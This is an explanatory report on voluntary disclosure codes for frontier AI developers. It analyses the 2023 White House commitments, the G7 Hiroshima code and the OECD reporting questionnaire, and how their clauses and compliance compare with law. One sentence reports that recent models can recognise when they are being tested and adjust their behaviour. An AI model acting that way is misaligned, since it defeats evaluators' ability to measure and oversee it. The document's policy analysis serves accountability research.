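# Voluntary disclosure codes for frontier AI developers: how their clauses are negotiated and how they compare with law

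## What a disclosure code is and what its clauses contain

A disclosure code for frontier AI is a written set of commitments to reveal specified information about AI models, which developers join voluntarily. The information usually covers what a model can do, what risks its developer found and how the developer manages them. Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability, though each code or law defines the group differently. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on the subject, uses "general-purpose AI model" for a model that can perform many different tasks and that other firms can build into many products.

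Governments and companies have agreed on voluntary disclosure codes since 2023. The main ones are the 2023 White House commitments and G7 code of conduct, the pledges companies made at AI summits in Seoul in 2024 and New Delhi in 2026, the 2025 EU code of practice, and the 2026 White House accord. California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws that require some disclosures.

Developers make most of their disclosures in two kinds of document. A safety framework states which severe risks a company tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a set danger level. A model report describes one model's capabilities, the risk tests the developer ran and the safeguards it applied. Companies usually call the published versions of these reports system cards or model cards.

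### Between a company policy and a statute

A disclosure code is a form of soft law, meaning that the parties have agreed on written rules but no court or regulator can enforce them as such. It falls between a company's own disclosure policy, which the company can rewrite when it likes, and a statute, which it has no power to change.

That description still covers very different arrangements. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) sorts international agreements along three dimensions that also fit AI codes well. Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds someone. A statute that requires a developer to publish its safety framework is legally binding, unlike a pledge to publish one. Precision is how clearly a rule specifies the conduct it requires. "Publish the test results within thirty days of release" is more precise than "share relevant safety information."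 Delegation is the authority the parties give someone else to interpret and apply the rule. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, has this kind of authority, but a developer that grades its own compliance has delegated none.

Each dimension is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others. Abbott and colleagues model hard law on the statutes of a developed legal system, such as a cap on a pollutant that binds everyone, states its requirement clearly and leaves enforcement to agencies and courts. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water binds its parties and is quite precise, but gives almost no authority to anyone else. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East–West accord on security, was moderately precise and explicitly non-binding. A detailed voluntary code for AI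 developers resembles the Helsinki accord more than a company policy, because several parties have agreed on the text and can hold one another to it through argument, though not in court.

Abbott and colleagues deliberately designed the scheme not to measure how demanding a rule is or whether anyone obeys it, since a non-binding declaration can have the same content as a treaty. A voluntary code may therefore be more demanding for developers than a statute.

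The effect of vague wording also depends on who interprets it. American antitrust law forbids "conspiracies in restraint of trade", a phrase that would mean little without the precedent courts have built around it. Where no court or similar body interprets a rule, those it governs end up interpreting it themselves. For reports on AI models, *From Principles to Rules* (2024) favours fairly specific requirements and says regulators and standard-setting bodies can write them.

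Softness is not necessarily a defect. Parties often choose it when they still disagree about the norms or want to protect their autonomy, and a weak instrument may lead to a stronger one. For example, the 1985 convention on the ozone layer bound its parties mostly to general aims, and the Montreal Protocol added detailed rules two years later.

### The seven parts of a clause

A disclosure code is made up of clauses, and each disclosure clause is one commitment to reveal information. A clause has seven parts: who discloses, what they disclose, to whom, when, how binding the commitment is, what exceptions apply, and who checks compliance. Readers need to examine these parts to know what a code will reveal. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) finds that even the most detailed regulatory frameworks underspecify what must be visible, to whom and under what conditions.

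An invented example of a clause is "Developers will publish the results of dangerous-capability tests before release." These tests measure whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Each row below changes only one part of the clause.

| Part | Original wording | Changed wording | What a reader can no longer learn |
|---|---|---|---|
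| Who discloses | "Developers" | "Developers that sell access to their models" | What tests found in models that a company gives away or keeps for its own use |
| What | "the results of" tests | "a summary of its approach to" tests | What the model could do |
| To whom | "publish" | "provide to a government agency" | Anything at all, unless the agency passes it on |
| When | "before release" | "within six months of release" | What the developer had found when customers began using the model |
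| How firmly | "will" | "will endeavour to" | Whether silence means a broken promise or a failed attempt |
| Exceptions | None | "except where publication would harm commercial or security interests" | Whether a missing result is dangerous, valuable to rivals or merely embarrassing |

The seventh part is already empty because the clause names no checker. A reader can see what a company published but cannot tell whether it left out an unwelcome result. Adding a sentence that lets an outside auditor compare the publication with the company's test records would fill the gap, while one that leaves compliance to the developer's own judgment would confirm that no outsider checks. PA Consulting's *Transparency in the Regulation of Online Safety* (2021), a review for the British regulator Ofcom, recorded the same criticism of social media companies, that nobody audited their transparency reports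 and readers therefore could not verify them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) accordingly lists signing a safety commitment, reporting on its implementation and supervision by a public authority as separate indicators.

Even a clause that is strongly worded throughout can leave a lot open. A company might report that its model scored "above human average" without saying which humans it used for comparison, a practice singled out by *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. A company might also publish results from an earlier version of the model, so *Evaluation Cards* (2026) recommends that reports identify the version tested and give a timeline showing which audiences received the results at each stage. And a requirement to disclose "before release" does not cover a model that a company never releases. *What Should Frontier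 AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers increasingly use highly capable models internally to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight.

Real clauses tend to adjust several parts together. In its Preparedness Framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI commits to releasing information about its test results for "major deployments", including the scope of testing and its reasons for deploying. Disclosures may be "redacted or summarized where necessary, such as to protect intellectual property or safety". The phrase "major deployments" limits which models are covered, and "such as" leaves the list of exceptions open. A separate provision sets a different rule for employees, who can request a summary of the test results, subject to limits for highly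 sensitive information.

Treaty drafters have long used similar exception clauses. The effect of a clause that lets a signatory withhold information depends heavily on who decides whether it applies. Abbott and colleagues contrast the European Convention on Human Rights with arms control treaties. Under the Convention, states may restrict some rights when "necessary in a democratic society", but a court reviews that claim. The arms control treaties let each state judge for itself whether extraordinary events justify withdrawal. The phrase "where necessary" in a company's own framework works like the arms control clause, because the company decides when it applies.

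### Who may know what

People who agree that developers should be transparent can still disagree about nearly every row of the table. An information norm is a shared expectation about which information may pass from whom to whom, and on what conditions. The concept comes from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). On her account, privacy means that information flows in ways that fit the setting, not that it stays secret. A patient who describes symptoms to a doctor gives up no privacy, but the doctor would violate the patient's privacy by passing them to an employer.

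*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) lists five elements of a complete information norm: the sender, the recipient, the subject whom the information concerns, the type of information, and the condition of transmission ("transmission principle"), such as consent, confidentiality or legal compulsion. Leaving one out creates ambiguity. In two large survey experiments that Nissenbaum cites, people interpreted incomplete descriptions of the same practice differently. A pledge of "transparency about dangerous capabilities" is ambiguous in this way because it specifies neither a recipient nor a condition of transmission.

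Nissenbaum wrote about personal information, so applying her scheme to a company's test results extends it. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) took the main step in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, which considers sensitive information in general and asks who should be able to know what, when, and what they may do with the knowledge. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) applied the question to AI. In a disclosure clause, the developer is the sender and the model is the subject. Timing, firmness and exceptions all fall under the conditions of transmission. The five elements don't include the checker, which is one reason a clause needs seven parts.

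Diamantis argues in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025) that the theory gives no determinate answers and that in court it would favour well-funded companies over individuals. Part of his argument is that new technologies have no settled norms of their own, so an analyst must first choose an older setting to compare them with. This is a serious objection to using the theory to decide which information flows are right. It matters less for describing what people expect, and his point about comparisons helps explain why expectations about AI differ so much.

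Suppose a developer finds that its new model, with safeguards switched off, helps novices plan a dangerous laboratory procedure much better than a search engine does. The developer may treat the finding as confidential business information, publishing a conclusion and giving the full data only to contractors and officials who promise secrecy. It may have a safety reason for this as well as a commercial one. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warns that such results often track a model's general ability, so competitors who see them may learn that they are behind and cut back on safety to catch up. A security agency is more likely to treat the finding like an unrepaired software flaw. It would want every detail at once, including the tasks on which the model helped most, and would want almost nobody else to have that information.

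For a consumer regulator, the nearest comparison is a product label. Buyers should get a plain warning before they pay, in a form that lets them compare different companies' models, but they don't need the test questions. For a researcher, the nearest comparison is a clinical trial, and the most important information is the method, including the tasks, the human comparison group and the model version. The researcher may also ask whether the model recognised that it was being tested, because recent models can do so and adjust their behaviour, as Rost (2026) notes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*.

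All four positions are consistent, and none is simply for or against openness. The agency wants more detail than the regulator does, but wants far fewer people to read it. A code has to address these expectations in one text, and its drafters bargain over which ones it will meet.

It is hard to satisfy everyone by sending each recipient a different portion of the result. Trask and colleagues describe a "bundling problem", in which people often cannot share one fact without revealing others because the recipient needs the surrounding material to trust it. A driver's licence, for example, discloses a name and address to someone who only needs to check an age, but a bar would not accept the date of birth cut out on its own. Similarly, the evidence that a model is safe may include the prompts that the agency wants to keep secret. The sender also loses control of information once it is shared.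 An auditor can examine the evidence on everyone's behalf, but then somebody has to oversee the auditor.

### Reasons for withholding and for disclosing

Exception clauses usually rest on one of three reasons, the most familiar of which is trade secrets. A developer has paid for its methods, and a detailed account of how it trained or tested a model could give them to rivals. Courts have accommodated this argument even when other people had much at stake. Rost recounts how the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a proprietary tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, although the court could not verify its method. The court required written warnings and barred judges from letting the score determine a sentence.

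The concern about model security is that someone could steal the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's controls. A published description of the company's defences might show a thief where to attack.

The remaining reason is that some information helps attackers directly, even if nobody steals anything. A report on how testers got dangerous help from a model may teach readers to do the same. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* urges developers, researchers and auditors to be careful about sharing such results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* marks the reporting items most likely to create this hazard and recommends that a third party attest to them instead.

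The broadest reason for disclosure is accountability. Rost, following the political scientist Mark Bovens, divides accountability into information about what an actor did, debate in which a competent body can demand reasons, and judgment that carries consequences. Disclosure supplies the information, and the debate and judgment depend on it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that policy should often favour disclosure to the public, because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice harm and governments have limited resources.

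Disclosure also helps customers decide whether to use a product, by telling them how it behaves or whether its maker trained it on personal data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) treats disclosure about personal data as a necessary first step that protects nobody without enforceable privacy law, and PA Consulting notes that consumers may not change their behaviour when they get better information. A firm that builds a product on someone else's model needs to know the model's weaknesses so that it can fit its own safeguards to them.

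The third reason is shared learning, which depends least on publication. A developer that discovers a new way around its safeguards can warn others whose models may have the same flaw. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) describes growing agreement among experts that developers should report safety information to trusted actors in government and industry. A closed channel can serve this purpose as well as a public report can.

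## The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden White House announced that seven AI companies had agreed to eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust. The seven were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

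The administration meant the commitments as a stopgap. The White House called them "an important bridge to government action" in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) and said it was preparing an executive order. The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

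### Who wrote the text

The fullest public account of the drafting is a few sentences in *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a 2023 Politico profile of Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who ran Biden's AI policy. According to the profile, the White House met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and Anthropic in May 2023 and told them to come back in a month with ideas for rules for their industry. Reed's office then worked with the companies on a document of what they might agree to. Some critics thought the result was toothless, and officials answered that it was what they could get in a month.

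Other reports add only a few details. Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay ‘Vigilant’ on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* (2023) describes months of behind-the-scenes lobbying. The Daily Beast's *Biden Reportedly Asked Obama to Help With AI Plan* cites aides who told NBC News that Barack Obama helped prepare companies to accept testing before release. The White House also consulted twenty governments, but it didn't include what any of them asked for in its announcements.

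No draft appears to be public. None of these accounts shows who proposed which clause, when Amazon, Meta and Inflection joined the talks, or whether the final disclosure clauses are weaker or stronger than the first version.

The outcome gives some hints about the negotiations. A New York Times report, reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *7 tech firms agree to AI safeguards after pressure from White House*, called the rules largely "the lowest common denominator" and cited experts who said the companies were already following them. It said the companies had two motives: to forestall or shape legislation, and to show that they were handling the technology thoughtfully. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an analysis by Ee and O'Brien for the research organisation GovAI, notes that the text doesn't specify how a company should decide whether to let anyone download its model.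 Meta had done this with some of its most advanced models, while most of the others were reluctant. A text limited to what all seven companies could accept would probably have had this gap, though this is inferred from the result.

### The two disclosure commitments

The official text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), sets out all eight commitments. Companies promise to:

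1. test their models by red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave or reveal dangerous abilities;
2. work toward sharing safety information with one another and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights from theft;
4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. help users recognise AI-generated sound and images;
6. report publicly on what their models can and cannot do;
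7. give priority to research on societal risks;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The second and sixth are the main disclosure clauses. The first adds a promise to describe red-teaming and safety procedures in the public reports.

| Part | Public reporting (commitment 6) | Information sharing (commitment 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Who discloses | Signatories that release a new model above the "industry frontier" | All signatories |
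| What | Capabilities, limitations, suitable and unsuitable uses, societal risks, safety tests | Standards and best practices, and possibly new capabilities, threats and ways around safeguards |
| To whom | The public | Other companies, plus governments, civil society and academia "as appropriate" |
| When | For each "significant" public release, with no deadline | No date |
| How firmly | Companies "commit to publish" reports, which "should include" the listed contents | Companies "commit to establish or join" a forum and "work toward" sharing |
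| Exceptions | Dangerous-capability tests that it would not be "responsible to publicly disclose" | None written |
| Who checks | Nobody | Nobody |

The reporting commitment is narrow because, in the July text, commitments that mention particular models apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text lists GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 among the models already released. No company therefore had to report on a model it was already selling. It is unclear whether "current" refers to July 2023 or to the time of each new release. Most later flagship models would qualify under the first reading, but under the second a company would not have to report on a model slightly less powerful than one a rival had already released.

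The White House changed this wording for the September signatories, whose commitments covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. This was a gain for disclosure, because under the July wording a new signatory whose best model trailed GPT-4 would have promised very little. The White House did not mention the change in its September announcement, so the reason for it is unknown.

The commitment on the report's contents is also looser than the document's introduction, in which the White House describes a duty to test for biological, cybersecurity and societal risks and to make "the results of those assessments public". Under the commitment itself, companies agree to report the results of adversarial testing, but for other safety evaluations they need only report "the safety evaluations conducted". A company could plausibly satisfy that by naming its tests without giving the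 scores. The commitment also sets no format, which makes it hard to compare different companies' reports.

The exception for dangerous capabilities doesn't mention trade secrets, so as written it is narrower than the one in OpenAI's own framework. But the developer alone decides what is responsible to disclose, and it doesn't have to reveal that it has left anything out.

Information sharing is the weaker of the two because its only firm promise is to set up or join a forum for developing shared standards. That forum "can facilitate" the exchange of information about new capabilities and threats, so a company that joined one and never shared anything would still have met the commitment. The clause may have no written exceptions because it doesn't require signatories to share any specific information.

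The White House's press summary was firmer than the commitments themselves. In AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an archive copy of the July fact sheet, the companies promise to share information "across the industry and with governments, civil society, and academia". They also commit to reporting publicly on "their AI systems", with no mention of the frontier limit. Someone who read only the fact sheet would have expected considerably more disclosure than the companies had promised.

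Even the soft clause had some early effect. Five days after the announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Ee and O'Brien suggest that White House backing might also ease fears that antitrust law forbids competitors from cooperating on safety.

### What the companies could show

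The first-year reviews were mixed. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* quoted Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies' safety work. He thought most companies technically met most commitments but often implemented them weakly. For example, several paid outsiders to report security flaws but excluded jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Grant Fergusson of the digital policy group EPIC complained that even where companies claimed thorough red-teaming, outsiders didn't know exactly what they had tested for or the results.

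*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) was the first systematic assessment of the companies' compliance. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the commitments' wording. Public reporting, for instance, became seven indicators, including whether a company reports its model's limitations and its safety evaluations. They scored all 16 signatories on every indicator, for a total of 480 judgments.

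For each judgment, Wang and colleagues looked for evidence that the company itself had published by the end of 2024, excluding leaks, journalism and outside analysis. Where an indicator concerned a particular model, they used the company's flagship. Two of the researchers scored every item independently and agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. They attribute much of the disagreement to the ambiguous wording of the commitments, which made it hard to judge whether a company had done what it promised.

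The average score was 53.3% and the median 50%. OpenAI came top with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 76.7% and Microsoft at 73.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69%, against 44.6% for those that joined in September. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places.

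These gaps don't show that signing early or joining the forum made companies behave better. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, and Wang and colleagues suspect the commitments suited the first group's business better. Some of the later signatories mostly don't develop models, so a promise to guard model weights barely applied to them.

The commitment to mark AI-generated sound and images scored highest, at 92.2%. This figure is inflated because companies that make no such models received the points automatically. The eight that do make them averaged 83.9%, still higher than the average for any other commitment. Public reporting averaged 64%, research on societal risks 55% and information sharing 53%. Red-teaming and work on society's great challenges both averaged 35%, and rewards for outside reports of flaws averaged 34.4%.

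Protection of model weights had the lowest average score of any commitment on both figures Wang and colleagues give, 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results. The difference matches the effect of Palantir's score, which is full marks in the detailed score table but zero in the text.

The scores for individual indicators are more informative about disclosure than the averages. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps to market them. Only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) earned the point for reporting safety evaluations. OpenAI missed the points for reporting limitations and appropriate uses, even though it had the highest overall score.

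In the information-sharing clause, the companies firmly promised only to join a forum. Every company earned the point for doing so, because all of them belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Nine showed that they shared information with other companies. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing with government, because they had agreements that let the institute test their models directly.

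### Compliance that nobody can see

The main objection to the study is that a company may comply without saying so. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish evidence. A developer might have excellent security for its model weights but not describe it for fear of helping a thief, or it might have given officials information that it isn't free to publish. A zero in the study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have complied fully.

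Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that it is fair to judge the companies on what they disclose, because the companies made high-profile public promises and have said they support transparency. They add that most companies could reveal more without harming their security or profits. At least one company had published enough to satisfy each indicator on model weights, which suggests that others could do the same.

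They also show why a company's own word is not enough. Meta claimed to have met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted only sharing that went beyond publication. Salesforce claimed credit for a reward programme for outside researchers but did not specify that it covered the company's AI systems. The public cannot hold a company to account if the company decides privately what a promise means and then announces that it has kept it.

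This is a strong argument for writing commitments differently, but a zero for model-weight security still isn't evidence of a broken promise, because for that commitment the study measures openness and provides little evidence about security. The objection is much weaker against the scores for public reporting, because there the companies promised to publish, and a company that published no safety evaluations can't have complied in secret. It could still argue that its flagship model fell outside the scope of the clause, or that the words "should include" left it a choice.

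The scores also can't show what the commitments changed. Bloomberg Government reported at the time that the package formalised and expanded measures already under way at major companies. A year later MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to the Benton Institute's summary, *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?*, the magazine found progress on red-teaming and watermarks but couldn't tell what difference the commitments had made.

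Wang and colleagues make three recommendations for future codes:

- **Precision.** A commitment should state its goal and what evidence would show that a company has met it. Technical detail can go in an appendix if the main text has to stay readable.
- **Targeting.** Commitments should fit a particular company or a particular role in the supply chain. A separate set of White House commitments in 2024, on sexual images made without consent, did this by giving Meta and Microsoft different duties.
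- **Public verification.** Companies should have to report on what they did, for example six months after signing, and make clear whether they changed anything because of the commitment.

The third would have helped most with the two disclosure clauses because it would have given outsiders something to check, but detecting a false or selective report would still have required an auditor.

### After the change of administration

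President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. The commitments were the companies' own promises and, as Wang and colleagues note, nobody revoked them. But they lost the support of the Biden administration, which had said in July 2023 that it would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities". That was the closest thing the code had to supervision. The White House pages about the commitments are now in an archive marked "frozen in time".

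Anthropic, a signatory, also removed its copy of the commitments from the transparency section of its website around the start of March 2025, apparently without notice, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, noticed the deletion, which included the pledge to share information about managing AI risks. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reports that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, then said the company still intended to honour its commitments.

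Whether the commitments still apply depends partly on their expiry clause. They were to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues" came into force, but the text doesn't specify whether a state or European law would count, or who would decide. A signatory that stopped publishing reports today could therefore argue that its promise had expired. The White House accord of 2026 is a separate agreement, made under a different president.

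## The G7 code of conduct and the OECD reporting framework

On 30 October 2023, three months after the White House commitments, the G7 published a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. The G7 is a forum of seven wealthy democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the European Union also takes part. The code sets out 11 actions, from testing models for dangerous abilities to protecting personal data. It is called the Hiroshima Process code after the city where G7 leaders started the work at their May 2023 summit.

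The G7 governments negotiated the code of conduct with one another, whereas the White House had negotiated its commitments with companies. The governments disagreed about whether anyone should check what companies did, and they put the question off in 2023. In February 2025 they answered it with a questionnaire that companies fill in about themselves. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose members are mostly high-income democracies, runs the questionnaire.

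### What the governments wanted

The clearest account of the negotiations is Deutsch and Nardelli's Bloomberg report *G-7 plans to ask AI companies to agree to watermarks, audits*, from the weeks before the code appeared. The report describes a draft of 11 guidelines that already included outside testing before release and public reports on safety evaluations. Unnamed people familiar with the talks said the countries were divided over monitoring, with the United States opposing any oversight and the EU wanting a mechanism to check compliance and publicly name companies that broke the code.

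The documented dispute was therefore about monitoring. Deutsch and Nardelli mention no disagreement over public reporting. The United States had already accepted public reporting in its July commitments and was urging the other G7 countries to adopt it.

None of the reports explains why the US opposed oversight. One plausible reason is that many of the leading developers were American, and a G7 monitor would have supervised them more closely than the US government did. The EU's position is easier to explain. It was already finalising the AI Act, so it had little to lose by asking for strict monitoring in the meantime. Foo (2023) reported for Reuters that Věra Jourová, a senior European Commission official, saw the code as a bridge until regulation was in place. The European Commission's *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* likewise presents the code as a complement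 to binding rules.

The other governments' positions are less clear. Foo describes Japan, which chaired the G7 that year, as more hands-off than the EU, but that was a comment on its general approach to AI. No available report gives a separate British or Canadian position on monitoring. The EU's largest members may not have fully supported its push for monitoring. In November 2023, Euractiv's *France, Germany and Italy push for codes of conduct* reported that the three countries wanted the AI Act to rely on codes without initial sanctions for the most general models, though a dispute about a different text doesn't show that they opposed G7 monitoring.

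According to techUK's *US and EU to draft an AI code of conduct*, Margrethe Vestager of the European Commission and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also discussed "monitoring and feedback loops" and external audits as possible contents of a separate, planned US–EU code.

The public had little time to comment. The G7 released draft guiding principles on 13 October, and the law firm Covington noted that the European Commission's survey on them would close a week later. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on international AI guidelines* reports that the ministers had already approved the draft for consultation and that the Commission used the survey to define the EU's position. Table.Media's *G7 agree on code of conduct for AI* (2023) reports that the governments reached agreement while Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, was visiting the United States, but it doesn't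 report who made concessions.

### What the code asks companies to disclose

Three of the actions in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* are mainly about disclosure. Action 3 calls for developers to report publicly on their systems' capabilities, limitations, and suitable and unsuitable uses. It closely resembles the White House commitment on public reporting, and Inflection AI's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* describes the code as building on the White House commitments.

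The G7 clause, Action 3, is broader in some ways than the July White House text. Developers should provide "meaningful information for all new significant releases", not just for frontier models. Their reports should include red-teaming results and details of safety evaluations, including those for risks to human rights. Action 3 also has no exception for test results that would be dangerous to publish.

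But the clause is less firm. White House signatories "commit to publish" their reports, while the G7 code says developers "should" do so and introduces the list of contents with "for example". The code describes itself as "voluntary guidance" and names no companies, so a developer that ignored it would break a promise only if it had separately endorsed the code.

Under action 4, developers should "work towards responsible information sharing and reporting of incidents" with other companies, governments, civil society and academia. The information includes evaluation reports, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. Unlike the White House clauses, action 4 includes the exception that "such reporting should safeguard intellectual property rights". This seems to cover only action 4, given its position in the text, but a company could try to apply it to public reports too.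 Under action 5, developers should disclose their risk management policies, which for a frontier AI developer would include its safety framework.

In the code's preamble, the governments "commit to develop proposals" for monitoring tools, in consultation with the OECD and others, but set no deadline. They also encourage organisations to support monitoring mechanisms "which we may explore to develop". Negotiators often settle disputes by deferring them, and the text and reported positions suggest that this wording let the United States accept a code without oversight while giving the EU a written reason to raise the subject again.

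### From monitoring to a questionnaire

In the Trento Declaration of 15 March 2024, issued under Italy's presidency, G7 ministers promised to develop mechanisms for monitoring how organisations applied the code. That spring, *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS with funding from the Japanese government, called the 11 actions "too vague for AI developers to subscribe to or implement". Members of the European Parliament told CSIS they hoped a more detailed version could count as evidence of compliance with the AI Act, but the EU later wrote its own code instead.

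The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), which reproduces the Italian presidency's account, reports that the G7 asked the OECD to find ways "to monitor the voluntary application" of the code by organisations. CSIS had recommended the OECD for this work partly because the G7 has no permanent staff. The OECD drafted a questionnaire with input from companies, academics and civil society groups.

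Twenty organisations from ten countries tested the draft in the summer of 2024. They included AI developers, start-ups, research institutions, and compliance and auditing firms. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on the pilot phase of the application of Hiroshima Process* dates the pilot from 19 July to 6 September, though the Italian account gives the start date as 9 July.

The pilot form was the OECD's *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024). It followed the code's 11 actions and combined open questions, tick-boxes and more than 20 yes-or-no questions. The OECD told participants to leave out confidential or proprietary information and said it would use their answers only to improve the form.

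The G7 saw the pilot's results on 18 September, and the OECD published a report on the pilot on 23 December. The Italian presidency planned to compare the form with other reporting schemes, remove duplication, streamline the text and build an easier online interface. The final form, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions under seven themes, and only one question calls for a simple yes or no.

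| Subject | Pilot form, 2024 | Final form, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Types of testing | Tick-boxes for red-teaming, outside tests and quantitative tests, with follow-up questions | A request to describe testing, plus a question about the use of outside experts |
| Metrics | "What metrics are employed for quantitative risk evaluation?" | Whether the organisation uses metrics "and if yes, with what caveats" |
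| Contents of public documents | A tick-box for each type of content, with room for comments | The same types of content listed inside an open question |
| Public incident reports | A separate yes-or-no question, then details | Part of an open question about sharing incident information |

Readers probably lost the most information when the metrics question changed. The pilot version required a company to name its metrics, but a company can answer the final version by saying that it uses metrics and that they have limits. Readers could also have used the tick-boxes to count how many companies claimed to publish red-teaming results.

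Streamlining made sense because the code's actions overlap and companies already report under other schemes. But the planned changes do not explain why particular questions lost their fixed answers. A company can tell readers more in free text than with a tick-box, if it uses the space well. After the first round, however, participants asked for structured response options and drop-down menus, according to the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*. The pilot form had already offered some of that structure.

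### Who filed the first reports

The OECD launched the framework on 7 February 2025, with 15 April as the deadline for the first round. By then "monitoring" had come to mean companies describing their own practices. Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2025) still called the framework a "monitoring mechanism", but the only assurance of accuracy was a box where filers confirmed that their answers were true. According to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, the OECD stressed that listing a participant was neither an endorsement nor a certification.

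CADE names ten companies that had pledged to take part in the first round. All but Amazon appear among the 19 filers in the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*. Of the other original White House signatories, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI filed, but Meta and Inflection are not on the list, even though Inflection had publicly welcomed the code. The rest of the list includes Japanese telecommunications companies, small advisory firms and a preparatory school.

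The fullest independent review of the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) framework is *The HAIP Reporting Framework* by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026). They read the 24 reports available by late November 2025, received 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed or used the framework. Japan accounted for nine of the filers and the United States for seven. Canada and Germany had two each, while Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea had one each. No organisation from France, Italy or the United Kingdom had filed, although all three countries belong to the G7 and Italy had led the work on the questionnaire.

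Even among the seventeen organisations in a task force that helped develop the framework, fewer than half submitted a report. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments could give companies a stronger reason to file by counting a good report in their favour in purchasing or funding decisions.

### What the companies answered

In September 2025 the OECD published its own analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, which draws on 20 organisations' submissions and describes its insights as preliminary. The OECD (2025) said in its press release that leading developers were taking "significant steps" to make their systems more secure, a claim based largely on what the companies had written about themselves.

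According to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a summary of the analysis, companies reported combining numerical measures with expert judgment, using red-teaming and secure test environments, and increasingly assigning AI risks to dedicated teams or committees. Larger technology companies described more advanced evaluation methods. Most organisations said they tell users when AI is involved, but technical ways of marking AI-generated content remained limited.

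Companies varied in how much they disclosed about training data. Some documented openly downloadable models thoroughly, while others, especially those selling to businesses, revealed less. Companies that sell to businesses often give information to clients privately, whereas those with consumer products tend to publish model reports. A public questionnaire therefore captures only part of what some companies disclose.

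Bogen and colleagues found that most answers, even the relatively detailed ones, were "high-level and difficult to verify". Companies described red-teaming programmes but seldom gave error rates or test scores. Most did not clearly separate current practices from planned ones. On privacy, they tended to say they had policies without explaining, for example, how they removed personal details from training data.

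The level of detail also varied by type of company. Smaller developers often described their testing in detail but their governance only briefly. Telecommunications and IT services companies carefully described their ethics committees and legal reviews but wrote little about risks specific to frontier models.

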